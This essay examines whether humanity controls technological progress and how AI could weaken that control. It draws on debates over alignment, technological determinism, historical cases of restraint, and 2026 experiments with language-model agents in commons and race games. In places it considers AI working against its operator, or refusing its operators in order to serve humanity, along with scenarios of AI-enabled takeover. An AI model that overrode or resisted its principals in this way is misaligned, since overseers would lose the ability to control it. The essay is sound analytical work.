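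One of the paper's authors called Greenblatt's objection a good one and accepted that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be sufficient. Kulveit was less persuaded and replied that it is mostly companies, states and other institutions that develop and deploy AI, not individuals, and that these institutions are much less aligned with people than they seem. He thinks human disempowerment is likely if AI systems are aligned to those institutions.

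### Aligned with a user, a developer or humanity

Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. An AI system is aligned with a user if it does what that user wants. It is aligned with its developer if it pursues the aims the developer intended. It is aligned with humanity if it helps bring about what people as a whole want, assuming their conflicting wishes can be combined fairly.

If alignment means alignment with a user, the wider loss of control is not misalignment, because people other than the users can lose their say even when every AI system does what its user asks. In case B, engineers at Alder and Birch ask their AI systems to speed up development of the next model, and the systems do. In case D, the systems obey the owner, who is their user.

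Alignment with a developer gives the same result in both cases, as long as the owner in case D developed the systems. The result would differ if the owner had bought them from a company that meant them to serve the public, because the systems would then obey their user but be misaligned with their developer.

If alignment means alignment with humanity, losing control over technological progress is a form of misalignment almost by definition. Suppose people as a whole want technology to develop more slowly. An AI system that helps speed it up is then misaligned with humanity, whatever its developer told it to do. A system aligned with humanity would have to refuse the engineers at Alder and Birch, or the owner in case D. To the person giving the order, it might look very much like the agent in case A, which works against its operator. Preventing the wider loss of control this way could therefore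 mean accepting a loss of control over particular systems.

AI systems might choose a pace and direction of technological progress that people approve of, while giving them no way to change either. These systems are misaligned only if staying in charge is counted among the things people want. Counting it allows loss of control to be reduced entirely to misalignment, but makes the reduction true almost by definition. It then means little more than that people would keep control if AI systems always made sure they did.

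The broad meaning also weakens the argument about priorities. Most people who talk about solving alignment mean something like Greenblatt's version, in which a system does what its designers intend. Solving that problem wouldn't make AI systems serve humanity when their designers want something else. One co-author of the paper suggested that the misalignment of civilisation itself may be a second alignment problem. If an argument uses the broad meaning to show that every loss of control is misalignment, and then the narrow meaning to show that researchers are already working on it, its two steps are about different problems.

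Greenblatt's claim is narrower and avoids this mistake. He worries about people using AI to seize power even if there are no serious alignment problems, so he treats something like case D as a separate danger. He also agrees that aligning AI to a target that is seriously misaligned with humanity as a whole could cause existential problems. But he doubts that *all* humans would lose power while AI systems did as their designers intended. Another participant had similar doubts, and asked for a plausible story in which power ends up with AI systems whose values no human endorses, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

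The difference matters most for races. Greenblatt thinks competition might leave power extremely unequal and the biosphere mostly destroyed, while humans survive and keep control through their AI representatives. Some humans would still decide what happens, so he could be right about human control in his sense. But if most people wanted to save the biosphere and had no way to do it, they would have lost control over the direction of technological progress, or never had it.

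### What competition would cost

How much danger remains once AI systems obey their developers is an empirical question. It depends partly on how much a company or country gives up by continuing to serve people. Suppose two AI-run companies earn the same return on whatever they reinvest. One reinvests 99% of its income, while the other reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. By the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold and is still more than two-thirds as large. If the second company instead spent half its income on people, it would have grown only about 100-fold and would be about 1% as large as the first. The threat that competition poses to people therefore goes from weak to overwhelming as the share of income spent on them rises from 5% to 50%.

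Christiano makes a similar point about influence in a passage that a participant quoted to Kulveit and colleagues. If unaligned AI had 1% of the world's resources and spent all of it on influencing the future, while humans spent a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence. This would be a one-time loss, and people would keep most of their influence. This assumes that people's own AI systems are about as capable as the unaligned ones and represent them faithfully.

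It is also unclear whom companies and governments will align their systems with. Kulveit's impression is that today's systems are not aligned to individual people, and that nobody seriously aims for this. One of his co-authors imagines a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI while officials argue over whether its constitution should put world peace or domestic interests first. The AI ends up with muddled instructions, which factions compete to edit. It comes to favour the growth of one power structure, while everyone else is permanently marginalised.

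The same co-author thinks the main question is how hard it is for rivals to coordinate. If it is easy, aligned AI may be enough to avoid the trap. If it is hard, people might walk into it "with eyes wide open", as Alder and Birch do.

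## The view that humanity never had this control

People can lose control over technological progress only if they already have some. Ben Garfinkel, who runs the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thinks there is a fairly strong sense in which humanity has never controlled its own future. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, or that slavery would become common. Nobody chose industrial society either, and hardly anyone understood the change as it happened. He thinks no generation can choose the future while competition is strong or societies drift at random, though a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence.

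Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which Garfinkel supervised, describes how competition could have spread farming against most people's wishes. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers could support larger populations and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. The hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

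Hunter-gatherers met no part of the working definition of control over technological progress. They couldn't agree on a goal across continents, see where farming would lead, or change the outcome. If a band refused to farm, others would farm its land instead. Hunter-gatherers were in a similar position to the racing developers in case B, except that the developers know they are in a race.

But Garfinkel's claim is about the overall shape of society over very long periods. Control over technological progress can be much more modest, such as the ability to delay a single weapon by ten years.

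### What people could still lose

If humanity never controlled its future, warnings about losing control must be about something else. Garfinkel suggests three clearer ways to state the worry:

- Even the most powerful people might end up with unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them.
- Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity may have a rare chance to take control of its future, by coordinating closely and making some decisions permanent, and might miss it.

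People can lose control over their own lives without losing much control over the distant future. Garfinkel mentions the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have only slightly less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers did twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. Satisfaction is separate from both kinds of control, since people could be delighted with technologies they had no say in or miserable with ones they voted for.

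None of the three requires misaligned AI. Garfinkel compares a missed chance to coordinate on AI with the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. That failure had much more to do with politics than with the technology's design. He thinks that people who believe solving alignment would almost guarantee humanity control of its future should expect less from alignment research, and that research on cooperation might become relatively more valuable. So he agrees with much of the case for calling the wider loss of control a separate risk, and disagrees mainly with calling it a loss.

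One reply to Garfinkel accepted that humanity has never controlled its future, but argued that it could still lose the potential to do so. Similarly, someone who misses the deadline for claiming an inheritance loses no money they already had, but is poorer than they could have been. Another reply went further and suggested that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so the transition is humanity's first and last chance to take control. The reply acknowledged that this is less likely than AI being one chance among several, but considered it important enough that most work on AI risk could reasonably bet on it.

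The bet depends on there being some reason to think AI could end the competition that kept earlier generations from choosing, and Assadi gives one. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems don't have to age, and people could copy them exactly or reset them to an earlier version if their goals drifted. If such systems made and enforced the important decisions, a civilisation could keep to whatever it had once chosen. But Assadi counts this as humanity choosing its future even if only "some group of humans" picked the goals, which could be case D, where one company or state decides and nearly everyone else lacks control. Garfinkel notes that missing the chance is bad only if the people who took it would have chosen a better future than the one that would otherwise have come about.

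One participant in the discussion felt that people were losing control because AI opens up futures that people today would endorse much less than those their descendants would choose without it. Garfinkel agreed that AI makes such futures possible, but thought the same had been true of agriculture by the standards of hunter-gatherers. He distinguished whether the outcome will be worse from whether people will have less freedom to choose it. AI could turn out far worse by present standards than farming did by the standards of its time, and people might still have as much choice as they ever had.

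Another participant objected that culture can matter for centuries. India, for example, has long had far more vegetarians than China. Garfinkel accepted the example but expects technology and economics to matter more over longer periods. He guesses that the average societies of 10,000 BC and 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much without technological and economic change. He calls this an intuition, and nobody has a way to measure it.

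### Does technology follow its own path?

Scholars argued about whether people control technology long before modern AI. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul defended an extreme version in *The Technological Society*. His subject, "technique", included methods of organisation and propaganda as well as machines. According to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, he thought technique had become independent of the people who created it and constantly required more technique. He believed people could not ignore or reverse it and could only go ahead.

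In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner defended a more limited version. He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. The remark contains two claims, that technologies arrive in a fixed order and that each brings a certain kind of society with it.

Heilbroner thought technologies appear in a roughly fixed order. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, most advances are small steps beyond what already exists, and scientists can predict in general terms what technology will be able to do decades later. He attributed the order to the limits of what people know and can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. Useful steam power required large iron cylinders, and even in the eighteenth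 century James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit a piston to one. Heilbroner called his evidence suggestive and did not claim proof.

Even if technologies had to come in a fixed order, people would still have a good deal of control. If coal power has to come before nuclear power, a society might still take fifty years to develop nuclear power, or decline to develop it. Heilbroner also thought that society partly decides where technology advances. The system of interchangeable parts, which lets a factory assemble a machine from standard pieces, appeared in France and then independently in England. It did not catch on in either country, for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no traditional guilds.

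His second claim was also cautious. A nineteenth-century factory, whoever owned it, needed workers who would come to one place and keep to the machinery's hours. The Soviet Union called itself socialist while using much the same technology as older capitalist countries, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said that the steam-mill produces the industrial manager. Heilbroner called this kind of influence "soft determinism", a term he borrowed from the philosopher William James.

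Heilbroner suggests that technological determinism is a problem of a particular period. Markets and science had greatly accelerated technical change, but the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary, so new technology seemed to arrive by itself. He expected the problem to last until there was far more public control over technology than existed in 1967. On this account, people lack control because they haven't yet built the means to exercise it, which doesn't imply that they never could.

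Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examined the idea of technology out of control as a theme in political thought. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the article on structural risk and now works at Google DeepMind, summarised Winner's concern in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said Winner feared that people who invent one technology after another might drift on a "sea of unintended consequences". People would lack control simply because they couldn't see where development was heading, even if nothing about its course was inevitable.

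### Competition as the mechanism

From about the 1980s, many historians and sociologists turned against determinism. When they studied how particular inventions came about, they found that people with ideas and interests made the decisions, not an independent force called "technology". A well-known argument against determinism is that a new technology only opens a door. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to gain an advantage. The others must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

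In this theory, people are freer to make small decisions than large ones. A few artists can work however they like, but if they want their art to be everywhere, they need money and must not offend anyone too powerful. A whole way of life needs resources to sustain itself, has to survive its neighbours, and must not ruin its environment in the long run.

Competition can work this way without constant war, because people anticipate war. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers using a wind tunnel to find out which wings will fail, instead of building each plane and watching it crash. Likewise, a government can adopt a weapon because it imagines losing a war without it.

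His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Early in the period, the government gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan kept a feudal order with samurai at the top for more than 200 years. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and said he would return within about a year for an answer on trade. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

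Dafoe says the Japanese forgot how to make firearms, which many historians dispute, since the country kept some matchlock guns throughout. The example is still good evidence for his mechanism, because Japan could choose its own technology only while the sea protected it and until somebody arrived who could overrule that choice. But it also shows people controlling the direction of technological progress for two centuries, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody ever has.

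Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that modern Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and hardly designs its cities out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly, but he thinks it still matters because politicians in almost every country can win support for reforms by warning that a rival is getting ahead.

The computer scientist Edward Lee argues that digital technology, including AI, evolves through mutations supplied by people, rather than being designed from the top down as engineers please. He concludes that people have much less control over the results than they believe. This is probably right about inventors, who rarely foresee what others will do with their inventions. But people can still steer evolution through selection. Dog breeders cannot design an animal, but they produced the greyhound and the dachshund by deciding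 which dogs had puppies. Customers, investors and regulators select technologies in a similar way. How much control this gives them depends on whether they can coordinate their choices or whether competition forces those choices on them.

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition has driven in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Three things could prevent one. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage. Countries could do the same by cooperating closely. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each society could ignore its rivals, much as Japan did when the sea protected it. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, should therefore put the probability of an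 evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get it below 1%, they would need to give each a chance of nearly 80%.

Modern experience may make people too optimistic about how much control humanity has over technology. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and restricting it probably makes them less competitive. Rich societies can afford such choices. Rapid change also protects them, because competition takes time to eliminate institutions that suit a given technology badly. If growth and invention eventually slow down, competition may have enough time to do so. Faster progress therefore increases control by weakening this selection between societies, but reduces it by leaving people less time to respond to each new technology.

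### How societies shape technologies

Social constructivists emphasise human choice and argue that inventions have no predetermined form. Early bicycle makers, for example, had competing ideas of what a bicycle should be, and nothing guaranteed the design we have now. People can also design technologies to serve political aims. Planners built the wide, straight boulevards of Paris partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly.

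Dafoe thinks both sides are right about different things. Researchers who study individual decisions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. He compares this to scientists who explain waves by the wind or thrown stones, and who laugh at a colleague for claiming that the water rises and falls with the Moon. The colleague is right about the tides, despite not being able to explain how the Moon causes them. Similarly, people may have been free to choose the shape of the bicycle but unable to avoid industrialisation.

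Constructivists also have a political objection. Dotson (2015) writes that the antidemocratic side of technological determinism is well recognised, and asks how people come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable. This belief can help to make itself true, because voters who think nobody can stop a technology won't ask their government to try, and companies can go ahead as if the voters had agreed. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of what is possible, or they will spend their effort where competition will counteract it. These positions are compatible, since people can waste a chance if they are wrongly told either that something is impossible or that it is easy.

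Changing the direction of progress would be difficult even without rivals, because somebody has to identify two feasible technologies, work out the consequences of each, and get people to invest in the better one. Dafoe notes that anyone who can reliably spot the next feasible technology could build a very good business on it. His favourite example of a missed opportunity is the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car. The example is modest, because seat belts make cars safer without requiring anybody to give them up.

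### Five cases of restraint

If nobody can control technology, attempts to restrain it should fail, or succeed only where hardly anyone wanted to pursue the technology. Five cases give some idea of how often this prediction holds.

**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before scientists warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to phasing CFCs out, and countries have since eliminated about 99% of the substances it covers. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. A fine for going fast would have had the same effect in the earlier example of Alder and Birch.

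Companies had only a limited incentive to keep making CFCs, because they could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits. Some manufacturers still cheated. Emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The ban was enforceable partly because anyone with the right instruments could detect the gas in the air.

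**Biological weapons.** The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and an international convention banning the development and stockpiling of such weapons came into force in 1975. No inspectors check that countries comply. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted to it only in 1992. The United States gave up relatively little, because germs act slowly and unpredictably and can spread to the attacker's own side, and it already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet programme shows that a government could judge the same incentives differently. The ban has probably made biological weapons rarer and less respectable, but for nearly two decades it failed to stop one of the world's two most powerful states from developing them.

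No cloned child has been confirmed in the thirty years since scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Dozens of countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and scientists widely condemn it. Assadi notes that very different countries have similar rules, although no world authority imposed them. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that national elites are merging into a global one that might in time act rather like a world government.

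The incentive to clone humans was weak. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts, few people want a cloned child, and an army or company gains nothing from one. But a single scientist can break such a norm. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had helped to create the first gene-edited babies, which most of his colleagues thought indefensible. The children had already been born when a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

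**Nuclear weapons.** Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities and inspected every country, and no country could have vetoed the penalties for cheating. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first. Whichever side moved first would have been exposed if the other broke its promise. Assadi calls this a commitment problem. Nobody can enforce agreements between sovereign states the way a court enforces contracts between companies. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the world's arsenals eventually grew to about 70,000 warheads.

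Attempts to limit the spread of the weapons went better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. Nine have them now, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. Most countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds they are trying to build a bomb. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave those countries less reason to build their own. Restraint worked for most countries despite the very strong incentive to build the bomb, but it didn't work for the countries that already had it.

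In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had stopped their own work towards mirror bacteria, warned that such organisms might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They asked other researchers not to create them and funders not to pay for the work. Scientists gave up little by holding back, because they were probably at least a decade away from making mirror bacteria and can produce mirror molecules for medicines without living mirror cells. The case is unusual mainly because people noticed the danger so early. The restraint is less than two years old, and nobody has yet had a strong reason to break it.

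| Technology | What people restrained | How long it has lasted | Incentive to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Production and use | Since 1987, with some cheating | Moderate, and falling as substitutes improved |
| Biological weapons | Development and stockpiling | Since 1975, with large-scale Soviet cheating until about 1992 | Disputed, even between governments |
| Reproductive cloning | Attempts to produce a child | About 30 years | Weak |
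| Nuclear weapons | Their spread to new countries, but not their invention | Since 1970, incompletely | Very strong |
| Mirror life | Research aimed at creating mirror bacteria | Since 2024 | Weak so far |

### Partial control, under some conditions

These cases refute the claim that people have never had any control over technological progress. Countries stopped making a profitable product already in use everywhere, which should be impossible under Ellul's theory. But people were most successful at stopping a technology when they had the least to gain from going ahead. A follower of Dafoe could argue that competition determined the outcome in each case, and that people only refused technologies that gave them no competitive advantage.

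Nuclear weapons are the best test of that reply, because many countries that could have built them had strong military reasons to do so. West Germany and Japan had American protection and so no longer needed a bomb, as a determinist might point out, but governments created that protection, partly to stop the weapons from spreading. The Montreal Protocol likewise made it more expensive to stay out. People seem to have had some control over incentives, and through them over technology.

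Restraint also depended on whether others could detect cheating. CFCs leave traces in the atmosphere, while a laboratory that makes anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. Restraint was easier, too, when few people had the means to go ahead. Only governments have been able to build a nuclear bomb, but one determined scientist was able to produce gene-edited children.

The cases show much more control over the direction of technology than over its pace. In each case, people stopped or limited one technology while others continued to develop, often faster than before. No society in these cases slowed technological progress as a whole, or wanted to. Tokugawa Japan comes closest, but only within one country.

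Five chosen cases also can't show how often restraint works. Most of them are well known because restraint at least partly succeeded, but it has also failed. In 1899, several European powers agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poison gas, but by 1915 they were using gas against one another's soldiers. Technologies that nobody pursued are also hard to count. If researchers dropped a dangerous idea fifty years ago, there may be no record of it, or the record may not show whether they were being careful or had lost interest.

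A long period of restraint also does not mean that the restraint will last. In 1850 an observer could have described Japan's policy on firearms as one of the most successful in history, but Japan abandoned it soon afterwards.

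## Whether AI that follows instructions would be enough

Greenblatt's argument for putting alignment first assumes that people with obedient AI systems would ask them where a race was leading and then change course. This would preserve control over technological progress only if the advice came in time and people could judge it for themselves and act on it together.

### Problems that can wait for better AI

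In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought consider the plan to align a superintelligence first and leave every other problem to it. They think this makes sense for some problems, such as drug discovery. If AI will soon search for new drugs far faster than people can, extra human effort on the search today mainly helps patients who need treatment before then. They also think work on nanotechnology can mostly wait, since the technology will probably arrive late in the acceleration of technological progress, when much better AI can help.

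Preventing people from seizing power can't be left to future AI, because they may seize it before the AI that could stop them exists. Suppose a general takes over a country using AI systems well short of superintelligence to run drones and monitor opponents. Two years later, a superintelligence could work out how to restore the old constitution, but it follows the general's orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI, since AI systems can take over more easily with help from people who already have some power. The general's position is a version of case D, and well-aligned systems make it more secure.

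Other problems arise late, but people can only deal with them early. For example, the United States and China could agree now that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will share the benefits. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, and the winner would otherwise take everything. Suppose also that the value of a share is its square root, so that a country cares more about its first tenth of the world's resources than its last. Without a deal, the race is worth this much to each country:

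½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5

If they agree that the winner will give the loser a fifth, it is worth more:

½ × √0.8 + ½ × √0.2 ≈ 0.67

Both countries gain by signing. But once one has won the race, keeping the promise lowers its payoff from 1 to about 0.89. An obedient adviser would recommend signing before the race ends and refusing afterwards, and would serve its country well both times. The deal therefore has to bind the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such commitments credible, although AI might help. Signing early also has a drawback, because many people want to reflect much longer before making lasting agreements. But Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals depend on shared uncertainty and so can't wait.

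AI researchers can also refuse to work for a company that crosses a line they care about, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to lose most of this influence once AI does their work.

AI systems that can help a general plan a coup can probably also help a parliament notice one, so good advice may not require superintelligence. But the parliament needs access to those systems and has to listen to their advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British officials in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best public models, and that officials choose advisers partly for loyalty and ideological agreement. More accurate advice won't help much if officials only want advisers who agree with them.

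### Assistants that each serve their own user

Researchers have studied cooperation between AI systems by putting language models in social dilemmas like the one Alder and Birch face. An early example is GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of models shared a resource such as a fishery. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, mostly because they couldn't reason about the long-term effects of what they took. Newer experiments help separate this shortsightedness from real conflicts of interest.

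Willis, Zhao and colleagues studied assistants that act on their users' instructions in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for selfish or public-spirited users. The strategies played three games of 20 rounds each. In one, the public goods game, each player keeps or contributes one unit per round, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. Everyone gets two units per round if all contribute and one if nobody does. But in a group of four, a player gets back only half of each unit they contribute, and in a group of 64 they get back about 3%.

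In the second game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the third, players harvest a stock that regrows. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of others whose assistants had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations of copying, where 0% welfare is the worst total the group could have achieved and 100% is the best.

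| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The large groups did badly because selfish instructions scored higher and users copied them, so making the assistants more obedient would not have helped. Small groups probably did better because some happened to consist entirely of cooperators, who scored well enough for others to copy them. The players were anonymous and couldn't communicate, and users could switch without penalty, so Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk, not forecasts. The few companies that develop the most advanced AI know one another and are more like the groups of four, while the many firms that buy AI to keep up with competitors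 are more like the groups of 64.

Conflicting interests were less of a problem in *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). In each run, four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each managed an electricity user with its own battery and access to a shared reserve. Each agent was prompted to keep its own service running and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The agents couldn't communicate. There were 180 runs of 24 rounds, with ten runs for each model in each of six conditions.

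The agents together needed 11 kWh per round from the reserve. All three models preserved the reserve when it could replace at least that much, and all three overdrew it when it could replace at most 9.17 kWh. Over the run, the reserve averaged between 39% and 58% below the level at which it refilled fastest, depending on the model. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured the size of this shortfall and did not count collapses.

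They also calculated that purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they gave each later round 5% less weight than the one before, but would have drained it if they gave it 10% less. The models behaved like the more impatient users, even though the models had been instructed to keep the service running throughout the run. This supports people who put alignment first, because a more farsighted assistant could have served its own user better and saved the reserve without any agreement.

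### When agents can make rules

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents governed themselves. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds. They wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them, and software enforced the laws that passed. Rehm tested eight models from four providers, with 40 runs per condition. A run counted as a success if the group lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved, even if the group had expelled a member.

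| Fish available | Rules | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | No laws | 52.5% |
| Plenty | Laws by majority vote | 75% |
| Just enough for five | No laws | 5% |
| Just enough for five | Laws by majority vote | 5% |
| Too few for five | No laws | 0% |
| Too few for five | Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Too few for five | Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Too few for five | Majority vote, with a shared reserve at the start | 27.5% |
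| Too few for five | One agent can pass laws alone | 15% |

It is uncertain whether laws helped when fish were plentiful, because the benefit was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. In the scarcest condition, the lake could eventually supply 28 units per round and each agent needed seven, so it could feed only four of the five agents. The agents often drafted laws to expel someone, but when the preview named the agent to be expelled, only 1.6% of such laws passed across the standard runs.

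To find out why, Rehm took one law and changed how it appeared on the ballot. The models approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no victim. An AI system can therefore find a remedy that would save the group and then reject it because of how the choice is presented. Every group that succeeded with extended reasoning had removed members, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with a shared reserve kept all five members. The fund that helped poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol similarly reduced what each country had to give up.

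Enforceable agreements can help even among selfish agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas with two or three players. All six refused to cooperate when they played only once. The researchers then tried repeating the game, showing players each other's past behaviour, letting them hand their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition was much less effective when players kept changing partners.

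A contract can work like the fine in the earlier example of Alder and Birch, except that the penalty goes to the other player. In the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains a player one point whatever the other does. A contract that makes a defector give 2 points to a player who cooperated would therefore be enough to make both cooperate.

Imitating successful players spread selfishness in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated, but it increased cooperation under these mechanisms. However, software enforced the contracts. AI assistants could draft a similar contract for Alder and Birch in seconds, but if the two developers were in rival countries, it might be impossible to make either one pay.

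### A simulated AI race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven models in a simplified AI development race between two to five companies. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5 and earns more points in that round. The race ends at random after at least five rounds, and the company in front wins 100 points. But the winner may then lose everything, and the risk is higher the more often it chose unsafe development. A winner that always did so has a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game.

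Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, its average length, and the highest chance of losing everything is 90%. Two companies that are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it wins the whole prize but has a 10% chance of losing everything, so it averages about 99 points. If both are always unsafe, each averages about 7. A company can gain a lot by cheating a little, but both do badly if this leads to an all-out race. The game leaves out harm to bystanders, since an unsafe company risks only its own winnings.

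Pham and colleagues first checked whether the models understood the game. Some models recalled the rules well but failed to keep track of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Giving models the correct arithmetic, or changing the answer format but not the rules, could alter their choices. This makes results from similar games harder to interpret, because a model that miscalculates may race even when its incentives favour restraint. Models that made unsafe choices about equally often differed in how they reacted to opponents, and adding competitors had no consistent effect.

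*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Pham et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which people played the same kind of race. Players who fell behind tended to take more risks. Their behaviour did not clearly differ between the two higher risk levels, but their opponent's last move and their own first choice seemed to affect it. If companies behave similarly, an adviser's accurate warning about the danger may not be enough to slow down a trailing company. However, the findings about falling behind and opponents' moves came from exploratory analysis, and the players were individuals in a game, not companies.

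These experiments can show that a group of obedient systems may do badly and which rules help, but not how often companies or states will face such dilemmas, because researchers chose the payoffs. Companies also have lawyers, regulators and boards, and states can negotiate for years before they act. Many of the models tested were AI companies' smaller, cheaper versions, but better models might not cooperate more. Tewolde and colleagues cite research in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less, although extended reasoning helped Rehm's agents. Better reasoning helps an agent foresee a collapse, but also helps it see how to profit from others' restraint.

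### Handing over judgement in practice

Even good advice may leave people with less control if they stop evaluating it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a strategy in which AI systems do nearly all the work of developing their successors and also make strategic decisions. It describes avoiding deference as "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as AI systems become more capable. If the strategy goes well, people may be safe, but they could be in much the same position as the officials in case C.

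The largest study of how people hand over judgement to AI in ordinary use is probably *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. The study used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. On a sample that people had also rated, over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human ratings on a four-level scale, which is a fairly loose standard.

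Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development. Some users sent AI-written romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted it.

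Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to others. Companies that train AI systems on such ratings may therefore teach the systems to encourage dependence. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, but the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

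The low rate for software doesn't show that engineers are keeping control over technology. Sharma and colleagues were measuring personal disempowerment, so they filtered out purely technical conversations and rated help with technical tasks as harmless. An engineer who let an AI system decide how to build its successor could therefore count as fully empowered, even though delegating that decision affects the direction of technological progress far more than delegating a love letter.

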